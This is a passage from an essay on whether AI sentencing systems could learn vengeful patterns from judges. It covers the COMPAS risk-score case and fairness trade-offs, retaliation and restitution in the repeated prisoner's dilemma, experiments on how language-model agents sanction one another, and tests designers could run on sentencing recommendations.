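Differences between judges can show that something other than the case affected a decision. Davis Vanguard's *Research Finds Judges’ Professional Backgrounds Linked to Higher Bail and Detention Decisions* (2026) describes work by Oded Oren and Chad Topaz on nearly 70,000 first court appearances in New York City. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were 3.9 per cent more likely to order detention. A system trained on those decisions would learn partly from the judges' careers. But the decisions concerned detention before trial, not punishment, and they don't suggest that judges with this background are vengeful. The gap also doesn't show whether those judges detained too many people or the others too few. Comparing judges can't reveal a bias they all share,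 such as an extra six months that every judge adds out of anger.

Reading the judges' reasons may not reveal what decided their cases. In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), the legal scholar Courtney Cox argues that a conscientious judge who is unsure which theory of law is correct may rationally publish reasons other than the ones that settled the matter. In her example, a judge is torn between two theories that give obvious but opposite answers. He flips a coin, then writes the opinion that the winning theory requires, because under both theories a coin toss is the wrong way to decide the case. If even an honest judge's opinion can leave out what decided the case, we can hardly expect an angry judge's opinion to mention the anger.

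We could separate the vengeful part of a sentence from the deserved part by adding an assumption. Suppose judges give 18 months when the victim has forgiven his attacker and 24 when he hasn't. If forgiveness removes the vengeance and leaves desert unchanged, the vengeful part is six months. But the claim that forgiveness leaves desert unchanged comes from a theory of retribution, not from the sentences. Judges may also be angry themselves, even when the victim isn't. So the developers would need some standard of what offenders deserve before they could learn from the judges what offenders deserve.

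Cox describes the same difficulty more generally. A machine's decisions may fit several objectives, some of which we would accept and others not, and we may find out which one it was following only when it goes wrong. One system might respond to how culpable an attacker was, and another to how angry his crime makes people. Worse attacks usually make people angrier, so the two systems could reach the same decisions in thousands of ordinary assaults. But they would reach different decisions about the murder of a hermit nobody knew. Cox adds that we are in a similar position with human judges, because we can't tell from their good record in easy cases which theory they hold.

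### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

The best-known American case about a sentencing algorithm concerned COMPAS, a system with a much narrower objective. Made by the company Northpointe, COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using his criminal file and an interview. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it in 2012 to help manage and treat offenders.

Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison anyone. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness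 of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. The state's supreme court ruled against him. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that judges may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community, as long as the score doesn't settle that question. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them.

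Bradley explained these limits by listing four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (incapacitation). COMPAS predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs. It doesn't measure blame, so she called it a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. She also required that judges receive written warnings. Two of the warnings were that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

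The distinction between permitted and forbidden uses is hard to apply. A judge who decides that an offender is too dangerous for probation has largely decided to imprison him. The court avoided this problem because the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. But he said so only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody could test his claim by repeating the hearing without COMPAS.

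The argument about sex shows how an objective determines which facts matter. Both sides seemed to accept that men reoffend more often than women on average, and Bradley concluded that a tool which ignored this would misclassify both men and women. That is a good reason to include sex in a prediction, but a man who breaks someone's jaw doesn't deserve a longer sentence because other men reoffend more often than women. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that someone who was young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and had been unsuccessful under past supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. Youth and unemployment may help to predict violence, but they don't make anyone more culpable.

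### Two kinds of fairness

Two months before the Loomis decision, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same proportion of people with that rating in each group did reoffend.

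The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how both findings could be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used four quantities:

- The base rate is the proportion of a group that reoffends.
- Precision is the proportion of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- The false positive rate is the proportion of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk, out of everyone who doesn't reoffend.

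A hypothetical tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50 and 30 per cent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
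| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A miss rate of 0.4 means that the tool catches 60 per cent of reoffenders, or 300 people in the first group. A precision of 0.6 means that those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone rated high risk, so 200 other people must have the same rating. The same steps with letters, where *p* is the base rate, *q* the precision and *m* the miss rate, give Chouldechova's formula:

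false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × (1 − *m*)

If a tool has the same precision and the same miss rate for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false positive rates for them must differ, unless it makes no false positives or catches nobody. In the Florida data that Angwin and colleagues used, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. A tool with equal precision for both groups therefore had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal miss rates, or both.

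The developers could equalise the false positive rates by lowering the first group's rate to 17 per cent while keeping precision at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent. Or they could let precision differ between the groups, but a high-risk rating would then mean a different likelihood of reoffending in each.

These errors turn into years if a court bases sentences on the ratings. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Suppose these are three years and one year for breaking someone's jaw. People who would never have reoffended then serve about five and a half months longer on average in the first group than in the second, because

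(3 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.17) ≈ 0.46 years

A retributivist would object to this policy even if the two rates were equal. The policy gives two extra years to everyone rated high risk, including the 300 people in the first group whom the tool rated correctly. They haven't committed their next crime yet, so they can't deserve to be in prison for it. Someone who only wants to prevent crime may accept that. They may also care more about equal precision, because it means that imprisoning people rated high risk prevents reoffending equally often in both groups. So we need to know what the sentence is for before choosing between these kinds of fairness.

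Chouldechova's result doesn't depend on why the base rates differ. Part of the difference may come from heavier policing of one group. The formula would still hold for the recorded crimes, but a tool that looked fair by those records could be unfair when judged by what people actually did.

### What courts use now

Risk scores remained in use after the controversy. *Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial* (Ross, Egler and Bastian, 2023) describes them as common practice in American sentencing, parole and bail decisions. They don't always lead to heavier penalties. US federal courts developed the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to improve the supervision of people after conviction, and a high score on it can bring someone extra help.

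Judges also don't always follow the scores. An opinion piece on the Greek news site Dnews cites research by Stevenson on Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessment compulsory in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but soon returned to their old habits.

In February, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a system from the company Learned Hand that uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Riverside County is testing it too. Judges have mainly used it in civil cases, but the Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to test it in criminal cases. The company says it checks the system for accuracy and bias but has not published the results. Court officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether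 it is safe to use more widely.

A defendant's lawyer can name and dispute the objective of a risk score, but a language model that drafts a sentencing order may have no separate objective for sentencing. It would draw on what it learned from human writing about punishment, which mixes deserved punishments with vengeful ones, as court records do.

South Korea is planning more directly for criminal cases, with a judicial AI plan adopted by its Supreme Court in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, reviewed Korean research on predicting court decisions and found no study co-written by an engineer and a legal scholar. They argue that even the choice of what to predict has legal consequences, and they want developers to treat predicting guilt, the applicable law and the sentence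 as three separate tasks. They also want culpability to constrain the design from the start, rather than serve only as a check on the finished system.

### Specifying an artificial judge

All of these systems assist a human judge. Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023), in *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, consider systems that could match or surpass human judges. They ask how developers could get such a system to follow any chosen set of values reliably, not which values it should have. They divide the problem into specification and assurance, which means checking that the system does what its specification requires.

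As Ross and colleagues summarise the argument, there is already a fair amount of agreement that courts should value things such as fair procedure, equal treatment and public trust, but nobody has stated these values precisely enough to build a system from them, above all for cases where they conflict. Suppose the public would trust the courts more if they gave ten years for breaking someone's jaw, but people who did this last year got two. Equal treatment favours two years, while public trust favours ten. A human judge can decide this case without saying how she would decide the next one, but developers have to give the system some way of deciding all of them. If they give public trust enough weight, they have in effect brought back the objective of satisfying the public.

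*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the normative problem of specifying how AI systems should act from the technical problem of making them comply. Better engineering would help with compliance, but it wouldn't determine how many years in prison someone deserves for breaking another person's jaw. Legal theorists have long worked on something close to the normative problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) points out that people who write laws and people who train AI models both use language to shape decisions that powerful actors will make in situations nobody can foresee. The comparison is useful but not wholly encouraging, because a written specification would also face Hart's question of whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers bicycles.

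Cox thinks that anyone who is unsure what a judge ought to do shouldn't just pick the most plausible objective and build it in. One of her reasons is that this can lead us to choose an option when another is at least as good on every theory we take seriously and better on one. Suppose developers are 60 per cent confident that desert allows anything from one to three years for the broken jaw, and 40 per cent confident in a consequentialist theory on which two years is best. If they build in only the desert range, the system may choose three years, even though two years is just as good on the desert theory and better on the consequentialist one.

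Her other reason is that picking one theory ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the developers are 60 per cent confident in a theory on which a third year in prison is very slightly better than stopping at two, and 40 per cent confident in one on which the third year is a grave injustice. A cautious person would probably stop at two years, but a system that follows only the more probable theory would add the third.

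Developers could try to build in the uncertainty as well, by weighting each theory by their confidence in it in something like the scoring formula. This would deal with both examples if they could say how bad a grave injustice on one theory is compared with a slight improvement on another. But a retributivist and a consequentialist don't measure a wrongful year in prison in the same units, and neither theory specifies how to convert between them, so the developers would have to choose.

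## When should an agent retaliate, and how much?

A court can punish a man who breaks his neighbour's jaw, but some agents have no court above them. Two trading programs that work for different companies may deal with each other thousands of times, and if one breaks an agreement, the other's only response may be to stop cooperating. Game theorists study this situation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they can use to calculate exactly how much retaliation is enough to deter, but not how much anyone deserves.

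### The smallest threat that works

In each round, Alice and Bob choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Alice's points first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alice and Bob play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both then get 1 point, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they play repeatedly, Alice can make her cooperation in the next round depend on what Bob does in this one.

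Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It may be less than 1 because Bob is impatient or because the game may end. If he cares only about his total points and there is an 80 per cent chance of another round, δ is 0.8.

Suppose they both follow the rule that if either defects, both defect for the next two rounds and then start again. Bob gains 2 points by defecting now, since he gets 5 instead of 3, but he loses 2 points in each of the next two rounds. Defecting doesn't pay if

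2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2

which means that δ must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Neither of them can gain by breaking the rule during the punishment, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1.

The harshest rule of this kind, called grim trigger, is never to cooperate again. Bob then loses 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + ..., which equals 2δ/(1 − δ). This is at least as much as the 2 points he could gain by defecting if δ is at least 0.5. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter him if δ is at least about 0.618, so endless punishment is needed only when δ is between those two values. With a δ of 0.8, Bob would lose 8 points from endless punishment, but the 2.88 he would lose from two rounds already exceeds his gain. Alice also loses 2 points in every round of mutual defection, so she too has a reason not to prolong it.

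Harsher punishment would help little here because Alice can only withhold her cooperation. If she could fine Bob 5 points in the next round, she could deter him even with a δ of 0.4. The calculation also holds only if the game has no known last round. If both know that round ten is the last, no threat can deter them in that round, so they both defect whatever happened before. That leaves no threat to deter them in round nine, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round.

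Once Bob has defected, he and Alice would both do better to skip the punishment and go back to cooperating. If Bob expects Alice to see this, her threat won't deter him. Anger can help, because an angry person may retaliate even when it no longer benefits them. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* observes that victims of defection will go out of their way to hurt the defector, even at further loss to themselves and with no prospect of future cooperation. This may leave the defector worse off even in a game played once, so a desire for revenge can prevent wrongs if others know about it beforehand. A program that always follows the two-round rule can make an equally believable threat without anger, as long as the other side knows that it follows the rule.

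### When someone makes a mistake

The best-known rule for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. Stainton would not call tit-for-tat revenge, because a player who follows it to earn more points in the long run has the wrong sort of reason. It also partly resembles restitution. As *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out, a defector who wants to resume cooperation must first cooperate while the other player defects, which returns his extra gain. If Bob is the defector, he gets 5 and then 0, while Alice gets 0 and then 5.

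That works if Bob accepts his bad round. But if he is also playing tit-for-tat and defected only by mistake, he copies Alice's retaliation, she copies his, and they take turns defecting. They now average 2.5 points each. Only another mistake can end the pattern, and it is as likely to leave both of them defecting as to restore cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) calls such slips "trembling-hand" errors, and assumes that each player makes them independently with a small probability. Over a long enough game, the four combinations of moves become equally common, so each player averages

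(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

This holds no matter how rare mistakes are, because accidental repairs become rarer too. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) calls tit-for-tat "too vengeful" for this reason.

An AI agent can make a mistake of this kind by formatting its answer badly. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), language models play for the same four payoffs, and the software records a defection if it still can't read a model's move after one retry. An opponent that plays tit-for-tat then retaliates in response to a formatting error.

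The two-round rule handles mistakes much better, because the player who made the mistake doesn't retaliate against the punishment. The next table gives results for different lengths of punishment. The last column is for players who each make a mistake in one round out of a hundred, and leaves out mistakes during short punishments.

| Rounds of punishment | Smallest δ at which it deters | Average points per round with mistakes |
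|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 2.66 |
| Endless | 0.5 | About 1 |

Lengthening the punishment from two rounds to ten deters a few more of the impatient players but lowers everyone's score by about a quarter of a point per round. Endless punishment deters almost no one else, and a single slip then ends cooperation for good.

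Other rules forgive more. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes several of them. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so one mistake does no lasting damage. But Bob can exploit it by defecting every other round, which gives him an average of 4 points and leaves Alice with 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat avoids such a predictable gap by forgiving at random. If Alice forgives a defection with probability *g*, Bob gains 2 points by defecting once, and by going back to cooperation he risks losing 3 in the next round. When δ is close to 1, defecting doesn't pay if

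3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2

so she can forgive up to one defection in three.

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If two players both follow it and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. With these payoffs, that one round of punishment is exactly on the borderline of deterring defection.

An agent can also forgive too much. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) finds that when players make errors, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, and the best reply to someone who always cooperates is to always defect. So a group that learns to forgive every defection can be exploited by anyone who defects on purpose.

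Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is in the wrong. Sarah Constantin, in *Contrite Strategies and The Need For Standards*, summarises a 1996 paper in which it does better than both generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. If Bob defects without provocation, he falls into bad standing. Alice can then defect once without losing her good standing, and Bob restores his by cooperating while she does. If Bob's defection was a mistake, each of them gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. Bob still gains nothing overall by defecting deliberately if δ is at least ⅔, because he gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round.

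But the players must agree about who started it. If Alice wrongly believes that Bob defected, she will retaliate and feel justified. Bob will see her retaliation as an unprovoked attack and retaliate in turn, and each will keep defecting, believing the other is in the wrong. Contrition therefore needs a shared standard of what counts as a wrong, which is why Constantin's title is apt. The neighbour and his attacker might not have one if each thinks the other started their quarrel.

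### Wrongs as debts

The online essay *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* proposes that, as a general policy, a wronged agent should treat the wrong as a limited debt, look for ways to repair the harm, and try to prevent similar harm in future. The agent should not look for ways to hurt the wrongdoer. Making the wrongdoer pay some or all of the cost of the repair also discourages him and others from causing harm carelessly.

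In the game, Alice loses 3 points when Bob defects. If he repays all 3 immediately, he keeps only 2 of his 5 points, and he would have had 3 by cooperating. Full repayment is therefore enough to deter him without extra punishment. This works because his defection reduces their combined total from 6 points to 5. If both follow the policy, neither can gain by departing from it. Other people can also help enforce it. For example, Alice might refuse to deal normally with Bob until he has repaid what he owes Carol. On this view, one job of governments is to make it generally known which actions create debts and how large the debts are.

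The essay's method for calculating some debts is to ask what it would have taken for the other person to agree. Suppose someone can gain $100,000 by an action that costs another person $20,000, and there is no time to negotiate. He could go ahead, repay the $20,000 and split the remaining $80,000 equally, leaving both $40,000 better off. The essay allows this only for some reversible losses. It would not work well for the broken jaw, because the neighbour might not have agreed to the blow at any price, even though the attacker can pay for surgery and three months' lost wages.

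Also, not every loss creates a debt. Alice may dislike Bob's haircut, but he owes her nothing for it. One commenter doesn't think a man who gains $100,000 by serving his customers better owes anything to a competitor who loses $20,000. The essay's author agrees that nothing needs to change where competition leads to good results. So to calculate a debt, people first need to know which losses they are entitled not to suffer, which is a large part of what definitions of justice were supposed to settle.

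People may also disagree about the amount. *to boldly code* describes two negotiating programs with different ideas of the best outcome. Each has effectively offered the other the equivalent of $48, so each limits the other's gain to that amount, less two cents as an incentive to agree. Both end up with $47.98, when they could have had $50. This is a mild way to handle an honest disagreement, and it leaves the argument about fairness unresolved.

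People may also treat compensation as the price of doing wrong. In the experiment in *Compensation and Incentives to Breach*, people were more willing to abandon a partner for a more profitable deal when the rules provided for compensatory damages. Economists may welcome this in business, where profit from the better deal can cover the damages for the broken one. It is less welcome if a rich man decides that hitting his neighbour is worth paying the medical bill. A penalty that rises with the harm does not guarantee good behaviour either. Miettinen (2008), in *Contracts and Promises*, shows that under such penalties, making an agreement efficient conflicts with giving people a reason to keep it in some kinds of partnership.

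Debts also create other incentives. *secondary forces of debt* notes that Alice has a reason to look after Bob while he owes her something, but Bob has a reason to want her to disappear. According to a reply on the same page, her heirs could usually collect a formal debt. Two programs that aren't subject to any court may have no heirs or formal debts, so the debtor may still benefit if the creditor disappears.

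### Harm as a means

The essay takes its rule against looking for ways to hurt people from a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and decision theory. He says that anyone who is "calculating how to pessimize a utility function" is doing it wrong. Pessimizing someone's utility function means making things go as badly as possible by that person's own standards. He also says it is wrong to think about how much somebody might get hurt, except to avoid it.

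One commenter objects that repair is often impossible, and that deterrence often calls for a penalty larger than the harm done in that instance. He gives the example of theft, where the chance of capture is so low that the penalty would have to be more than most thieves can pay. In the game, making Bob repay his 3 points deters him only if Alice succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. The commenter also thinks that punishment is often right for a child who skips school or verbally abuses a classmate. Another replies that skipping school has no victim and that punishment would give the child no reason to learn.

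His other objection is that in many real situations Alice has no power to punish Bob, whereas the games in the essay give her some. The author accepts that if a selfish Alice alone decides how to divide $100, and nothing else depends on it, she will keep it all. He also argues that even selfish people have reason to set up institutions that enforce fair treatment, because they benefit from them. That may be true of people with roughly equal power, but it is harder to see why someone who can already take what he wants would pay for a court to stop him.

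The best reply to the objection about deterrence comes from the commenter who disagreed about truancy. He reads the proposal as a rule about how to search for a response. An agent should look for ways to prevent the harm from happening again, and it may choose one that hurts the wrongdoer, but not because it hurts.

This is a sensible position, but it weakens Yudkowsky's rule considerably. Anyone who uses a deterrent penalty has to consider how unpleasant it will be. We found the two-round punishment by calculating how many points Bob would lose, and the two-cent penalty between the negotiating programs works only because it is a loss. The essay says that the goal should never be to do something unpleasant to a person for its deterrent effect, yet it supports repayment partly on the grounds that it discourages wrongdoing. These claims are compatible if Alice demands only what repairs her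 loss and treats the deterrence as a bonus, but then she can't deter a thief who is caught only once in ten attempts.

If harm is allowed as a means, the rule still forbids the neighbour from breaking his attacker's jaw to make him suffer. It lets him do so to stop further attacks, if no gentler method would work. The difference is his reason for acting, and people can be wrong about their own reasons, like Stainton's teacher who marked down the students who had complained about her.

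The rule also excludes much of what retributivists want to keep. In the island case, a positive retributivist has a reason to send the rapist to a real prison even though this would make nobody safer. He isn't trying to make the man's life as bad as possible, so he obeys the part of Yudkowsky's rule about pessimizing. But he is choosing an amount of hardship for a purpose other than avoiding hardship, and he can't defend it as prevention. The weaker version of the rule therefore prohibits both his punishment and the avenger's, although their motives differ and only the retributivist accepts a limit.

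The proposal replaces both retribution and revenge with restitution and deterrence, so it doesn't show where the line between the first two lies. Someone who doubts that wrongdoers deserve to suffer may think this an improvement. But if an attack misses, there is no loss for restitution to repair, and deterrence can require more punishment than the attacker deserves. The essay's limit on the debt would prevent that excess, but a debt no larger than the loss may not deter. An agent that follows the proposal has to decide whether to keep the limit or exceed it to deter attacks.

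### Sanctions among AI agents

Researchers have started to test how language models respond to one another's defections, but the results may depend on details of the set-up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma and varies only the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the model's memory. Any experiment of this kind needs similar checks before it can support scientific claims.

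*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of restitution. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each apologise to and compensate the other, and then asked both for their next move. A model that had defected while the other cooperated had 0 penalty points, and its victim had 10. The defector could reduce the victim's penalty by adding the same amount to its own.

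| Model that had defected | Paid compensation | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Cooperation resumed after every payment with two of the models, but seldom with the others. Claude and its victim both cooperated more often after Claude apologised without paying (9 of 16 times) than after it paid. Mistral's victims had some reason for suspicion, because the copy that paid them defected again in 12 of the 30 trials. The models chose whether to pay, so these figures don't show that paying caused anything. The payments were also too small, on average, to fully compensate the victim. In two of the three versions of the game, the victim would have needed 8 points to be as well off as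 if both had cooperated, and a payment of 5 only divides the penalty equally.

Another test is whether models punish the right agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), small open models played a common-pot game like the one in which students fined a cheat. Punishers again paid 1 unit for every 3 they took away. Among people, the chance to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of a possible 20, but among the models it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. At three of the six model sizes, those who had contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish those who had contributed less. The models showed little sign of revenge, since being punished in one round had almost no relation to punishing others in the next, but their punishments didn't deter free riders either. These models had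 at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, which may play quite differently.

By contrast, an agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) retaliated by less than its opponent's offence and stopped when the offence did. The agents earn most together if each chooses 3.75. When the experimenters made the opponent choose 5.625, the agent went up to 5. When the opponent dropped to 2.5 in the next round, the agent immediately returned to 3.75. This was a single controlled test, however.

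Models may also set penalties too low when left to choose them. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population by the second iteration when the model chose the penalty, while higher penalties set by the researchers led the agents to cooperate. Someone also has to be willing to punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) lets agents choose each round whether to join an institution whose members can sanction one another, and points out that each member would prefer someone else to pay for the sanctions.

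Perhaps for that reason, the agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026) left enforcement to an authority. They discussed what rules their group should have in 30 runs, and never proposed that an agent should pay to reduce another's earnings. They proposed only penalties that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. They may have been repeating what people write about rules, which is mostly about official penalties.

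An authority of this kind can be as unforgiving as grim trigger. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another for breaking a norm, and an agent that is removed earns nothing for the rest of the game. The simplest version removes every agent that anyone reports. Since the agents compete for a limited total reward, one could profit by reporting an innocent rival, and the paper then looks for mechanisms that are harder to abuse.

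## What can designers specify without a definition of justice?

Designers who want a system that nobody can abuse can list the likely abuses and check for each one without first defining justice. Nozick's five marks of revenge can serve as such a list for sentencing. None defines revenge, but designers can use each one to choose a change to a case that should not affect the sentence.

### Five tests on one case

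Suppose a system recommends 24 months for a man who broke his neighbour's jaw. The court's testers change one thing in his file and run the system again. The table shows invented results.

| Mark of revenge | Change to the file | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| It is personal | The victim is the judge's cousin | 30 months |
| It answers a mere slight | The attacker once lawfully reported the neighbour for building without a permit | 24 months |
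| It takes pleasure in suffering | The neighbour's letter to the court is furious instead of calm | 29 months |
| It has no internal limit | The legal maximum is fifty years instead of ten | 60 months |
| It follows no general principle | Twenty other attackers fit the reason the system gave | 11 to 38 months |

The extra six months for the judge's cousin look like favouritism. Testers should also include cases where the victim is connected to the company that built the system or to the clerk using it. Hu and colleagues used the same method when they altered details in Chinese court documents. The law sometimes counts a victim's status, for example by punishing attacks on police officers more heavily, so testers need a list of ties and statuses that shouldn't count. They can agree that being the judge's cousin shouldn't count without agreeing on how much punishment someone deserves for breaking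 a jaw.

The system passes the test for slights. The testers could also remove the blow and leave only the report about the building work. The right answer would then be no punishment, which is easy to reach because the system only has to detect that nobody has committed a crime. Adding the slight to a real assault is a better test, since a few extra months are easy to overlook in a sentence the man would receive anyway. The report should be old and unconnected with the quarrel, because otherwise it might help explain why he attacked.

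Nobody knows how to measure pleasure in a program, so the third test uses the victim's anger, which an avenger would want to satisfy. Anger can also be evidence of harm. A neighbour may be furious because he still can't chew, so both files should contain the same medical report. Barton wants victims to have a say, so he might not call the extra five months a failure. A court that agrees with him would have to decide how much say victims get and test for that amount.

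If the offence set the limit on the system's recommendation, a higher legal maximum would make little difference. Here the recommendation more than doubles, which suggests that the legal maximum was limiting it. A new maximum may also mean that the legislature now takes the offence more seriously. To rule this out, the file should explain that legislators raised the maximum with much worse assaults in mind. The testers should then increase everything else that lengthens the sentence and see whether the recommendation levels off.

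For the last test, suppose the system's stated reason for a 24-month sentence is that the injury was serious and the attacker had no weapon and no criminal record. Twenty other cases fit that description, but their sentences range from 11 to 38 months, so something else must have affected them. A system could pass this test by giving a reason so detailed that it fits only one man. The testers can prevent that by accepting only reasons that apply to a fair number of cases.

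A language model may also recommend different sentences for an identical file. If repeated runs typically differ from their average by 6 months, and the testers run each version *n* times, the typical error in the gap between the two averages is

6 × √(2/*n*) months

They need 12 runs of each version for a gap of five months to be at least twice that error, and 288 for a gap of one month.

### What a pass would show

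A system that gave ten years to everyone who broke a jaw would pass all five tests. Each test compares a system's recommendations with one another, so it can't detect excess punishment that is the same in every case, including any that every judge adds out of anger. A pass shows only that certain facts made no difference within the range the testers tried. That is still useful to the attacker, who would know that his sentence didn't depend on who his victim was related to.

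Failing a test doesn't prove that a sentence is revenge either. The system may be erratic, or have picked up a habit unrelated to revenge. It is safer to treat each test as a separate requirement than to add up the passes, which would repeat the mistake of counting marks, because a case could pass four tests out of five and still be clear revenge, like the bereaved parent's.

### Can a system without anger be vengeful?

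Someone could object that these tests are meant to detect revenge, which a program can't take. On Rosebury's definition, revenge requires resentment, and Stainton thinks it also requires the concept of revenge. If a program resents nobody, then nothing it recommends is revenge. On this view, courts could get rid of vengeance by handing sentencing over to machines.

This is right if "vengeful" describes a motive. But the word can also describe a pattern of decisions in which sentence lengths vary with what an avenger would care about. Either can occur without the other. The judge who had loathed the attacker since school, but gave him exactly the two years he deserved, had a vengeful motive that did not affect the sentence. A program trained on the decisions of angry judges may have no motive at all, yet still add five months when the victim is angry, because the judges did. It resembles Stainton's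 hired man, who acts on somebody else's grudge.

The attacker serves the five months either way. The absence of resentment affects whom we should blame, but it isn't a reason for the extra time.

Responding to anger without a good reason is a fault in a system, even if the pattern isn't really vengeful because nobody involved wants revenge. Denying that a machine can want revenge also creates a problem for anyone who agrees with Duff that punishment should condemn the wrongdoer. If a program can't resent the attacker because it has no attitudes towards him, it probably can't condemn him either. It could calculate his sentence, but somebody else would have to condemn him.

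### A ceiling set by desert

Designers can also build limits into a system from the start. They could set a ceiling at the most that an offence could deserve, and let other aims choose the sentence beneath it:

sentence = the smaller of the ceiling and what the other aims recommend

This is limiting retributivism without its lower limit. For the broken jaw, the ceiling might be 36 months. People who disagree about much else could accept a ceiling, because they only need to agree that some sentences are too long.

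Designers would still have to agree on a number for the ceiling and, harder still, choose a good aim for setting sentences below it. The ceiling limits the damage a bad aim can do, but if the aim always favours more prison, as satisfying victims did in the scoring formula, every attacker gets 36 months. The most that anyone could deserve for a broken jaw then becomes the standard sentence.

How designers build the ceiling also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) warns that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent will respect people's rights if it learns by maximising a reward. He notes that perhaps the most promising technique tends to respect such constraints only approximately. Designers can avoid this problem in sentencing because a prison term is a single number, so they can leave the ceiling out of training and apply it afterwards with a line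 of ordinary code.

But that line of code does not protect the man if the same system also decides what crime he committed. Classifying the blow as attempted murder would raise the maximum sentence by many years. A court should therefore decide the offence before the system calculates anything.

### A range with reasons

What an offender deserves may not determine an exact sentence, so designers could have the system give a range and the reasons for going higher or lower. For the broken jaw, it might give 12 to 36 months, and list the neighbour's three months off work as a reason for a longer sentence and the attacker's clean record as a reason for a shorter one.

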